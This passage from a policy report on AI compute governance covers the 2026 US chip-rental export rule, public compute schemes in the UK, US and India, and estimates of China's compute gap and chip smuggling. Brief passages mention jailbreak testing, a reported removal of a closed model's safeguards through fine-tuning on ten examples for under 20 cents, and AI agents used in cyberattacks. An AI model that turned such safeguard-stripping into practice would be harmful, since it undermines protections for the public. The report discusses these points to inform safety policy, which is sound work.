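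BIS also warned that if a country tolerates evasion of the rule, the United States may restrict imports from it, require new licences for chips or lower its status under American export controls.

In the Johor example, the rule now requires the server maker to get a licence because of the destination and, if it knows about the customer, because of the use as well. Small changes to the facts would change the result.

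| Change to the example | Licence because of the user? | Licence because of the destination? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| The customer rents 600 chips | No | Yes |
| The customer's parent is headquartered in Tokyo | No | Yes |
| The customer only runs a shopping site's recommender system | No | Yes |
| The data centre is in Norway | Yes | No |
| The data centre has an American parent | Yes | No, if the exporter reports as required |

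#### Other changes

The rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Framework, including its control on exporting the weights of large closed models trained in the United States. BIS also made it harder for some chip designers to show a foreign factory that their advanced chips fall outside the controls. Without this change, a company that could neither buy nor rent American chips might design its own and have them made in a third country.

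BIS now treats renting more leniently than owning in one respect. Under its January 2026 policy, a Chinese-owned data centre outside China faces a presumption of denial when it tries to buy chips, while a foreign data centre that wants to rent to a Chinese company gets case-by-case review. Egan and Heim's argument is a reasonable defence of this difference, because a rental can be ended.

### Which risks BIS named

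In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentioned only circumvention, national security and the aim of promoting American technology abroad. In the rule itself, BIS wrote that advanced models could support military and intelligence activities, such as "developing more effective weapons of mass destruction", cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption. It also listed advanced conventional weapons, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation".

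Several of these harms also appear in the summit papers, but those papers focused on non-state actors, and the Diffusion Framework mentioned "non-experts". The November passage concerns governments that already have weapons programmes and want better ones. It doesn't mention amateurs or people losing control of an AI system.

This makes the rule a national security measure under the test used earlier. A French or American developer with no safeguards can rent the same 2,000 chips, and BIS does not require a licence based on who the user is. That is consistent with worry about China's armed forces, but it would make little sense if the government thought the models themselves were dangerous.

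The exemption for recommender systems is harder to reconcile with the threats BIS listed, which include disinformation, because these systems select what social media users see. BIS may have meant only that recommenders are not useful for writing propaganda or designing missiles. The exemption also lets cloud companies keep their ordinary business with Chinese retailers and social media firms, which may be substantial.

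Supporters in Congress cited both security and competition. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would close loopholes, keep chips "out of ill-intentioned hands" and help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

### The Megaspeed investigation

BIS issued the rule during a controversy over Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Its deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 because they suspected it had routed restricted chips to buyers in China (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*,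 2026). Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month.

On 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, BIS placed Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, the register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. ChinaTechNews describes one of the six as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Applications to supply any of them face a presumption of denial. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not state that any diversion had occurred. The day after the listing, Liang reported in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) that the American and Singaporean investigations were continuing.

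The rule's timing suggests a connection to Megaspeed, though BIS didn't name Megaspeed as a reason for it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reports that Commerce officials were already under criticism while finishing the text, and that the rule could help them answer it.

If the allegation is true, it mainly supports better tracking, and perhaps the five-country licences, because secretly moving restricted chips into China was already illegal. It is much weaker support for the rule's controls on renting, which had been lawful, so companies had no need to hide it.

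### Objections to the rule

#### The choice of countries

*Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) criticises BIS for giving no country-by-country account of its evidence for calling the five countries risky. Singapore is a regional centre for distributing technology, and Malaysia and Thailand have large electronics industries. Such places would be useful to smugglers, but also to any honest company. The article also points out that BIS hasn't shown how much of the problem calls for new licences and how much for better enforcement of existing ones.

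The Entity List decision addresses part of this complaint. The seven companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so BIS has at least identified specific suspects in three of the five countries. Officials may also have evidence they can't publish while investigations continue. Neither point does much to explain why Brazil was included.

The exemption for American companies lets an American cloud company bring chips into Johor without a destination licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one and wait. There is a security argument for this difference, since American authorities can more easily question and punish a company headquartered in the United States. But the exemption also gives American firms a commercial advantage in five growing markets, so BIS would have had an economic motive for it even if no chips had ever been diverted.

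Two Singaporean ministries responded that they were consulting companies about the controls' effect on business and "do not condone" firms using ties to Singapore to evade other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

#### Enforcement

BIS can't see inside a data centre in Johor, so it relies on the operator to identify the customer and report honestly. A Chinese developer could rent through a chain of shell companies. It could also tell the operator that it was running a recommender system and then train something else on the same chips. Software that sorts workloads might not catch a disguised job.

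A customer could also rent from many unrelated providers. Fifteen data centres with 740 chips each would individually stay below the threshold, but together they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about nine months. Training one model across fifteen sites is still difficult, and connecting them for the purpose might make them "linked" data centres under the rule. However, no single provider would be in a position to notice the whole run.

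These weaknesses matter less for the largest customers. At the rental price used earlier, 750 chips cost about $100,000 a day, and a provider that collects that much from one customer can fairly be expected to find out who owns the customer. BIS can also cut off the supply of new chips to operators who deliberately avoid checking, which is a strong sanction as long as they want American chips and can't get good enough ones elsewhere.

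#### Cost and speed

Companies had three days to read the 132-page rule between its filing and its taking effect. BIS issued it as an "interim final rule", which let it skip the usual prior consultation, as Johnson reported. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, when data centres with existing Chinese customers will have less than a month left to obtain their licences. They therefore have to prepare applications before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

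One argument for acting this quickly is that several months' notice would have given Chinese developers time to sign long rental contracts and data centres time to stock up on chips. The threshold exempts most small customers from the end-use control, but providers must still check them, because a provider must know who owns a company before it can tell whether the threshold applies.

#### The legal basis

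BIS made several assertions about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese customers before the rule, and Morrison Foerster call these assertions "contestable". The companies concerned had good reason to think they were acting lawfully, given what BIS had told the industry in 2009 and 2014.

BIS has a better argument for the future, because it is regulating the chips and not the computation. Wiley thinks the rule narrows the old position on cloud services without overturning it. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS direct authority over remote access, which would be more useful the more BIS relies on treating a new customer as a "transfer" of chips that never move.

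## Public computing power as a safety measure

BIS wants fewer companies to be able to rent large numbers of advanced chips. Other public bodies, in the United States and elsewhere, fund wider access to them, sometimes citing safety as a reason. The clearest example is the UK, which gave this reason at the summit it hosted in 2023.

### The UK's AI Research Resource

On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ministers tripled the budget for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a set of public supercomputers, to £300 million. The machines would help researchers "discover how to make the most advanced models of AI safe", according to the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*. The government's Frontier AI Taskforce would get priority access for its work on risks such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. The aim of making models safe is a safety reason in the narrow sense,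 because it applies to a dangerous model regardless of who built it.

The computers opened in July 2025, a year later than planned. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Narayan (2026) told Parliament that Isambard-AI in Bristol had about 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn in Cambridge had 1,024 Intel chips, and that neither had grown by April 2026. According to Cambridge University Hospitals, Dawn supported more than 350 projects and has since been replaced by a new machine, Zenith.

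In the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), ministers promised over £1 billion to expand AIRR from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030. (One exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second. The 2025 figure works out at more than 3 × 10^15 per chip, over three times the speed assumed in earlier examples, presumably because it counts faster and less precise arithmetic.)

Users get time on the machines, measured in GPU-hours, but do not own the chips. The limits below come from Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, and those for start-ups come from the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

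| Route | Who may use it | GPU-hours | How time is allocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, industry and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | Rolling applications, decided quickly |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organisations | Up to 20,000 | Rolling applications, decided quickly |
| AI Open Access | UK researchers and AI developers of any kind | 50,000 to 1.4 million | Competition with fixed deadlines |
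| Sovereign AI | Start-ups the government has chosen to back | Up to 1 million | The Sovereign AI Unit decides |
| AI Security Institute | The institute | Not published in the roadmap | The institute decides |

According to the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), applicants to the 2026 Open Access competition reviewed each other's proposals, and officials used a partial lottery to choose among good ones. Businesses had to pay a share of their project's costs. The criteria for assessing proposals included fit with one of six priority areas. Engineering biology, fusion energy and medical research were among these areas, but AI safety was not.

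Safety research therefore depends mainly on the separate track for the AI Security Institute. The institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public compute, but that figure is the value of the machines, not of the institute's share. Its own budget is £66 million a year. It uses its computing time to evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses, and study the risks of the most advanced ones.

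Outside researchers can also get computing power through the Alignment Project, a fund led by the AI Security Institute for work on keeping AI systems under human control. The fund can give grantees dedicated cloud computing as well as money, and its 2025 grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. By the time the institute announced the first 60 grantees, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

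By 2025 the government's reasons for the whole programme had changed. The roadmap is mostly about growth, scientific leadership and "sovereign capability", and safety is the purpose of one track. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the first official evaluation, published in November 2026, covers only the set-up and early operation. It is too early to judge from the evaluation whether AIRR has made any model safer.

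### The American and Indian programmes

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, started the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. President Biden had required it in the same executive order that created the American reporting threshold. Public agencies and companies contribute the machines and cloud credits that make up NAIRR. Researchers and teachers based in the United States submit proposals to use them. The first call for proposals favoured work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

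The programme survived the order's revocation. NSF has set up a permanent operations centre, which the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run together (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). It is also spending $100 million on regional computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). NSF justifies the hubs on the grounds that they will speed up scientific discovery and widen access for researchers, students and educators. As in the UK, safety was prominent when the programme began but much less so two years later.

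India subsidises time on chips that mostly belong to private cloud companies. Under the IndiaAI Mission, the companies offer this time at agreed prices, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill for eligible start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies. By late 2025 the government counted about 38,000 chips of various makes in the scheme, at an average of around 65 rupees an hour, which is less than a dollar, compared with the $5.60 assumed for an H100 in earlier examples. The subsidised computing is mainly meant to help Indians build AI, and the mission funds safety research separately.

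### Testing other people's models

The most direct safety argument for public compute is that people outside the large companies need chips to check what those companies release. British officials wrote in 2023 that an average academic group couldn't afford to run or adapt even an open-source model.

Testing a model's safeguards takes a modest amount of computing power. The weights of a leading open-weight model take up about a terabyte, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a researcher needs at least 13 chips to load the model and might use 16. A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours would keep 16 chips running for 26 days. That is long enough to try many jailbreaks, or to find out how much retraining it takes to remove the safeguards.

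A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so a university with a million hours on Isambard-AI still can't examine Claude's or GPT's weights unless the company agrees. The AI Security Institute tests leading models before release because developers let it, and more public compute wouldn't replace that permission. Public compute does help indirectly, by letting researchers train small models with known faults and see whether a new test finds them, although a test that works on a small model may fail on a much larger one.

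### Power in a few companies

The second argument is about who controls the technology. Training general-purpose models has large economies of scale, which creates a "winner-takes-most" market, according to a policy brief from the Global Solutions Initiative (2024). The brief lists a lack of democratic control among the social costs. If only a handful of companies can build the most capable systems, they also decide which risks everyone else runs, and few outsiders have the means to prove them wrong. A government could have this worry about its own companies, so the argument passes the test for a safety reason. It becomes a national security reason when the objection is that the companies are foreign.

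Public programmes are too small to change the balance of computing power between governments and companies much. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, Isambard-AI's Nvidia chips amount to less than 0.4% of the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. British officials accept in the roadmap that public machines will supply only a small share of the country's compute.

The programmes also rely on the companies they might be expected to counterbalance. Nvidia, which already supplied Isambard-AI, donated more computing power for AI research in Britain in October 2026, according to Meese's *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia* (2026). The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory (EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026)). The laboratory may do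 excellent work with that help, but companies that supply the resources used to check them can also withdraw those resources.

An opinion article in the Deccan Herald makes a related criticism, that giving people access to AI is not the same as giving them power over it. It presents India's right-to-information law and the public audits built into some welfare schemes as examples to follow. A government could place similar requirements on AI companies without buying any chips.

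### A stake in the rules

The third argument is diplomatic. Countries that benefit from advanced AI have more reason to join agreements that limit it, whereas a country with no chips may see a proposed limit as a way to keep it behind. *Voice and Access in AI*, an Oxford white paper, looks for ways to give excluded countries more access and say while meeting the security and commercial concerns of the leading AI states.

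The usual precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and pursue disarmament. International inspectors check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Most of the world joined, though India never did. The bargain is harder to copy for AI because inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but chips used to train a crop-disease model can later train a dangerous one.

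Governments could have made such a bargain in New Delhi in February 2026, where they took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The summit declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, describes the charter as a framework to promote access to "foundational AI resources", support innovation suited to local needs, and strengthen resilient AI ecosystems. The framework is voluntary and non-binding, and the description doesn't specify an amount of compute, a supplier or a date. It also sets no safety conditions for the countries that would benefit, so the charter offers access without the commitments that the nuclear bargain required in return.

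"Diffusion" is vague enough for almost everyone to accept. Harvard's Ash Center pointed out that it could mean the number of people using AI tools, the number of local businesses building on them, or AI's share of the economy. Kavita Bhatia, who runs the IndiaAI Mission's operations, contrasted it with the concentration of resources, according to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology*. The Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) welcomed the charter on the economic grounds that the long-term gains from a general-purpose technology come from its spread. None of these readings depends on the safety argument. There is also no sign yet that any country has accepted a limit on AI in exchange for compute.

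### The open-weight paradox

In April 2026 an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District made the stronger claim that restricting access can itself make the world less safe. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) is mainly about limits on open-weight models, but its argument begins with computing power.

Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with GPUs, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. Most countries therefore can't train an advanced model, and their best way to get one they control is to download somebody else's. If rich countries block those downloads and offer nothing in their place, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services, and suppliers outside Western regulation. Governments would then see less of what people do with AI, and the dangerous uses would continue.

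Gomes supports this with evidence of evasion. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong open-weight model in January 2025 despite the export controls.

This evidence shows smugglers getting round restrictions on chips and employees getting round restrictions on public chatbots, but none of it concerns restrictions on open-weight models. It also leaves out the people who gave up. A restriction that drives a third of users to hidden channels and stops the rest may still reduce the danger, unless the remaining third are the users who pose it. That is quite likely if the concern is terrorists, but not if it is ordinary companies.

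Gomes also argues that closing models doesn't address the real weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model by retraining it on ten examples through the company's paid service, for less than 20 cents. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't prevent the attack, but it lets the company screen the training examples and close the attacker's account, which nobody can do once others have downloaded the weights.

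Gomes's own remedy would not cover laptops either. Gomes would leave the models open and build controls into AI chips, which would keep signed records of large training runs and report regularly to an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. But a retraining job that costs 20 cents is far too small to trigger a record, and the consumer hardware on which people run downloaded models would not have the controls. Ansari's survey, published the same month, also found that most of the necessary chip technology still needed research.

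Gomes concedes that restrictions can reduce real risks, particularly from extreme capabilities, and that older chips would escape the new controls for years. These concessions leave a narrower claim that is more useful for compute policy. Gomes expects more people to stay where someone can see them if restriction is combined with monitored cloud services and subsidised access than if it is used alone. That seems right for people with nothing to hide, because someone who can get free time on Isambard-AI by filling in a form has little reason to rent chips from a smuggler.

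### How much capability public compute could spread

Chips that help one researcher find a model's dangerous abilities can help another create them, so critics can argue that a government that subsidises both is funding part of the risk. Whether this matters depends on how much computing power the government provides.

At the speed assumed in earlier examples, one GPU performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million GPU-hours.

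| Public compute | GPU-hours | FLOP | Share of a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway award | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 0.01% |
| Largest award to a Sovereign AI start-up | 1 million | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.4% |
| Largest AI Open Access award | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2% |
| The whole 2026 Open Access competition | 8 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | 12% |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 48 million | 6.9 × 10^25 | 69% |

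Even the largest British award is far too small for a frontier training run, at a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The $100 million American hub programme would pay for about a quarter of such a run at the rental price used earlier. India's 38,000 chips could in theory finish one in about 11 weeks, but only if all were as fast as an H100 and a single user could link them across several companies' data centres.

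Public compute is generally large enough to test a frontier model and too small to build one, which is good for safety. But any fixed level of capability may come within its reach as the compute needed to achieve that level falls. If the need falls tenfold a year, in about 20 months the largest Open Access award will be enough to match what takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the need only halves each year, that will take between five and six years. The newest models should stay out of reach in either case, since British officials expect the frontier's demand for compute to grow 10,000-fold by 2030 while AIRR grows twentyfold.

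The general reassurance that public awards are too small to be dangerous doesn't hold for biology. The revoked American order's biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP is only about 69,000 GPU-hours. Many Open Access awards could be larger than that, and engineering biology is one of the competition's priorities. An earlier AIRR call in June 2025 listed AI for biosciences alongside AI for defence and national security. Most of this research is presumably harmless or beneficial, like the work on cancer vaccines that Dawn supported.

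The Open Access competition assesses how applicants will handle ethics and responsible research. But the reviewers are other applicants, so a fusion physicist could be judging whether a protein model is safe to build. One could fairly expect a government that gives safety as a reason for public compute to have a specialist check each of the larger biological projects, and to decide in advance whether the team may publish its model's weights.

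### Combining restriction with provision

A government can consistently restrict compute for some recipients and provide it to others if it is willing to state why it treats them differently. The United States denies chips to China's armed forces and gives American scientists free time on NAIRR. Both policies follow from wanting an American lead in AI, but not from a fear of dangerous models, which would also call for conditions on the American users.

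The two policies conflict when a government restricts a country whose cooperation it needs. The AI Diffusion Framework would have allowed India a basic allocation of 50,000 advanced chips from 2025 to 2027. India's public scheme alone had about 38,000, though some were older or slower chips that might not have counted toward the limit. Brazil endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and nine months later it was on the list of five countries that need an American licence for advanced chips. Neither country has much reason to think that accepting limits leads to access.

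Expanding public compute also conflicts with any attempt to stop frontier training altogether. A system twenty times the size of the present AIRR could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month if ministers gave the whole system to one project. Public support could turn some start-ups into frontier developers.

Lending computing time avoids much of this because the operator keeps control of the chips, as Egan and Heim argued about commercial rentals. The UK already reserves the right to pause projects for urgent national needs. A country with plenty of chips could offer hours to foreign researchers on the same terms, with closer checks on biology projects, while still refusing to export the chips. Safety researchers would lose very little under this arrangement, because they need only a few weeks on a few dozen chips.

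Governments that want independence would lose much more. Arthur Mensch complained in New Delhi about who controls the off switch, and the lender controls it when a government borrows computing time.

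## Whether restricting compute reduces the risks governments name

Withholding chips or computing time makes people safer only if whoever a government is worried about ends up with less compute and is less able to do harm as a result. Researchers have measured the effect on China's access to compute fairly well. There is little evidence on whether having less compute makes an actor less able to do harm, and almost none for some of the risks.

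### How much less compute China has

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) compared Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They estimated that Horinger had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity and expected it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

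The estimate relies heavily on satellite images. AI servers need a lot of cooling, so the cooling equipment on a building indicates how much power the servers inside can draw, and coloured streaks around the fans show that they are turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines this evidence with what Huawei has disclosed about its chips, and estimates that the site had 170 megawatts of computing equipment in August 2026, equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. An update in late November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, gives the American site the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, which would reduce Horinger's capacity relative to that site's to about 5.5%.

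These "H100-equivalents" compare chips by their theoretical arithmetic speed. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out that real systems fall short of that speed because of network delays, hardware failures and uneven workloads. Huawei's chips probably lose more speed than Nvidia's because Huawei's software is less mature.

At 40% of full speed, as in the earlier examples, all of Horinger would need about five weeks for a 10^26 FLOP training run, and Colossus 2 would need two days. A run a hundred times larger would take Colossus 2 about six and a half months and Horinger almost ten years. So the controls haven't kept China below the threshold in American state laws, but they make much larger runs very hard for it.

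The gap is similar for the two countries as a whole. About 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China is shorter of good chips than of buildings or electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, about 2.3 times as much.

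The controls' contribution to the gap is harder to determine. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies around 60% more than it would without controls. It also cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. Together, these differences would produce a 6.4-fold gap (4 × 1.6), which is close to the observed one. Most of it would come from lower spending.

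Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee, likewise blamed both the controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. But the controls probably account for some of the low spending too, because companies can't buy chips that nobody is allowed to sell them. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, reports that Chinese firms have said they want millions of American chips, worth tens of billions of dollars. Their orders in a year when neither government interfered would be strong evidence of how much the controls reduce spending, but there has been no such year recently because Beijing has restricted imports as well.

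### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first listed cases from 2024 and 2025 in which someone allegedly diverted chips from legitimate supply chains. These add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about 90% of them from two cases, one against employees of the server maker Supermicro and one concerning Megaspeed. Prosecutors haven't yet proved most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but a lot of smuggling presumably goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling, a guess influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.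 After these adjustments, its estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second method starts with the sellers in China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of grey-market dealers by the volume each one handles and got about 700,000. This sort of evidence is patchy. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that the sellers' claims were probably unreliable. The two methods give fairly similar totals, which is mildly reassuring, though each depends on a guess about sales that nobody saw.

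More recent figures suggest the upper half of the range. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. At the power draw used earlier for an H100 cluster, that would be about 1.2 million H100s. If many of the chips are newer, they would provide more compute than that many H100s.

Part of the evidence comes from customs records. When a company ships a Taiwanese server to Malaysia and someone then moves it to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, but China records an import of Taiwanese goods. China's reported imports of Taiwanese servers are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Some of these are ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, so the mismatch alone doesn't prove much. The prices are more suspicious, because servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia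 cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines.

Nvidia's records might narrow the estimates of how many chips have been smuggled to China, but senators who questioned Jensen Huang on 3 December didn't get a number. Huang said he probably became aware around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, by McGuire, a Council on Foreign Relations analyst who favours strict controls, proposes that investigators work with Nvidia and its customers to count the chips that went to each data centre in Southeast Asia. Such a count would improve the estimates more than any further modelling, and the location checks in the Chip Security Act could keep it up to date.

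Smuggling on this scale shows a serious weakness in the controls, but it doesn't mean they have failed. Even 1.6 million H100-equivalents is only slightly more than Colossus 2 now has at one site.

### The gap between models

A sevenfold gap in compute hasn't produced a comparable gap in what models can do. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the American lead before the latest restrictions at three to six months. Chan estimates the gap at "several months or more". Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, rate China level with the G7 and its partners on AI models, but consider the G7 side dominant in chips and cloud computing.

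The earlier formula for how long a developer must wait gives a rough check on these figures. With a seventh of the compute, a developer would be about 21 months behind if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, 10 months behind if it fell tenfold, and 8 months behind if it fell twentyfold. Chinese developers are closer than most of these numbers imply. (The comparison is loose, since no developer uses a whole country's chips.)

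One explanation for how Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones despite the controls is that algorithms are improving very fast. Anthropic instead calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese developers have done so only through talent, loopholes in the controls, and large-scale copying from American models. Anthropic competes with these developers and would gain commercially if governments accepted this account, though the account may still be right.

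The next year should provide a reasonable test. Parekh writes that in November 2026, Washington and the American AI companies moved against smuggling, foreign rental and copying. If Anthropic is right, the American lead should grow well past nine months by the end of 2027. If Chinese models are still three to six months behind then, either compute matters less than supporters of the controls believe or the new enforcement has failed. To tell which, researchers would need to track Chinese compute as well as Chinese models. They still couldn't easily separate the effects of the three restrictions, because all three started at about the same time.

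### Military use

American officials first justified chip controls by citing China's military modernisation. Data-centre capacity and public benchmark scores don't measure that modernisation, and no public estimate shows how much compute China's armed forces use or how much they have had to do without.

A general shortage of chips doesn't necessarily leave the Chinese military short. If smuggled chips were about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, the country had roughly two million H100-equivalents. The military could have taken 20,000 of them, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in about five months, and left 99% for everyone else. A government that treats a weapons programme as urgent can give it chips first. In that case the controls mostly hurt Chinese civilian companies, and affect the military by slowing progress on the models those companies build.

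The controls should have more effect on uses that need a lot of compute continuously, such as sorting surveillance footage from a whole country or running thousands of AI agents to look for flaws in foreign software.

Supporters of the controls stress that chips could easily move from a company to the army. Khawam reports that the Defense Department lists Tencent, a likely buyer of H200s, as a Chinese military company. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS found that American officials would struggle to verify the promises exporters make about end users. This is a good reason to doubt that the January 2026 conditions keep H200s away from the military. But it also weakens the case for denying sales, because the army could just as easily take over the chips Tencent already has.

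Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The comparison conveys how dangerous he thinks advanced AI will be in the hands of a hostile state. It fits chips less well, because a first warhead would greatly increase the danger from North Korea, while the effect of chip exports depends on their quantity, and one more chip would add little to China's two million. According to Khawam, the January rule could allow exports of nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, which would be about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

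Showing that controls reduce military risk would require evidence of a Chinese military project that was late, smaller or worse because it lacked chips. Procurement notices might contain such evidence, and intelligence agencies may know of several cases, but officials have cited none in the published rules.

### Strict enforcement or managed sales

In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compared two possible US policies by the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms. A higher ratio means a larger American lead.

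Under the transactional policy, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American computing power, but only from the large American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium Group also varied how fast China expands its own chip production, which neither policy fully determines.

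| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow growth in Chinese chipmaking | Gap in 2030, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The strict policy doubles the compute gap in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. That would set Chinese developers back by only about three and a half months if the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, or about seven and a half months if it falls threefold.

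By 2030, the growth of China's own factories affects the size of the gap about as much as American policy does. If those factories expand slowly, the strict policy leaves a gap more than three times as large as the transactional one, but if they expand quickly, the gap is 5 under the strict policy and 3 under the transactional one.

Critics of the controls dispute the table's assumption that policy doesn't affect how fast Chinese chip production grows. Suppose strict enforcement causes fast growth, because Chinese companies must then buy Chinese chips, while managed sales keep growth slow. The gap in 2030 would then be 5 times under either policy. Strict enforcement would still produce a much larger lead in 2027, and that lead would matter more than the 2030 gap to anyone who expects the dangerous period to come early.

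Both scenarios require the United States to stop smuggling and unregulated rental first, since there is little point in negotiating over access that Chinese firms can get anyway. Rhodium Group thinks neither will happen in full. It expects Washington to drift between them because officials fear Chinese retaliation and the people with influence in the White House keep changing.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a more deliberate compromise. The United States would sell China a limited number of chips, none better than those Chinese companies can already make in commercial quantities. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers better hardware than they could buy at home. As of 2026, this would rule out the H200, because Huawei's most powerful chip has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. The proposal is therefore stricter than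 the policy BIS adopted in January.

### Criminals and small groups

Criminals rarely train their own models, so we can learn little about them from the compute gap between countries. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought access to closed models from illicit resellers. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, though the methods weren't new.

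An export control on chips would have stopped neither method. An attacker needs perhaps 16 H100s to run a large, downloaded open-weight model, which would cost about $2,150 a day at the rental price used earlier. Sixteen chips is far below the 750 at which BIS's rental rule begins, and the rule targets only Chinese and other restricted customers. The attacker may not need to rent chips at all. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform to spread.

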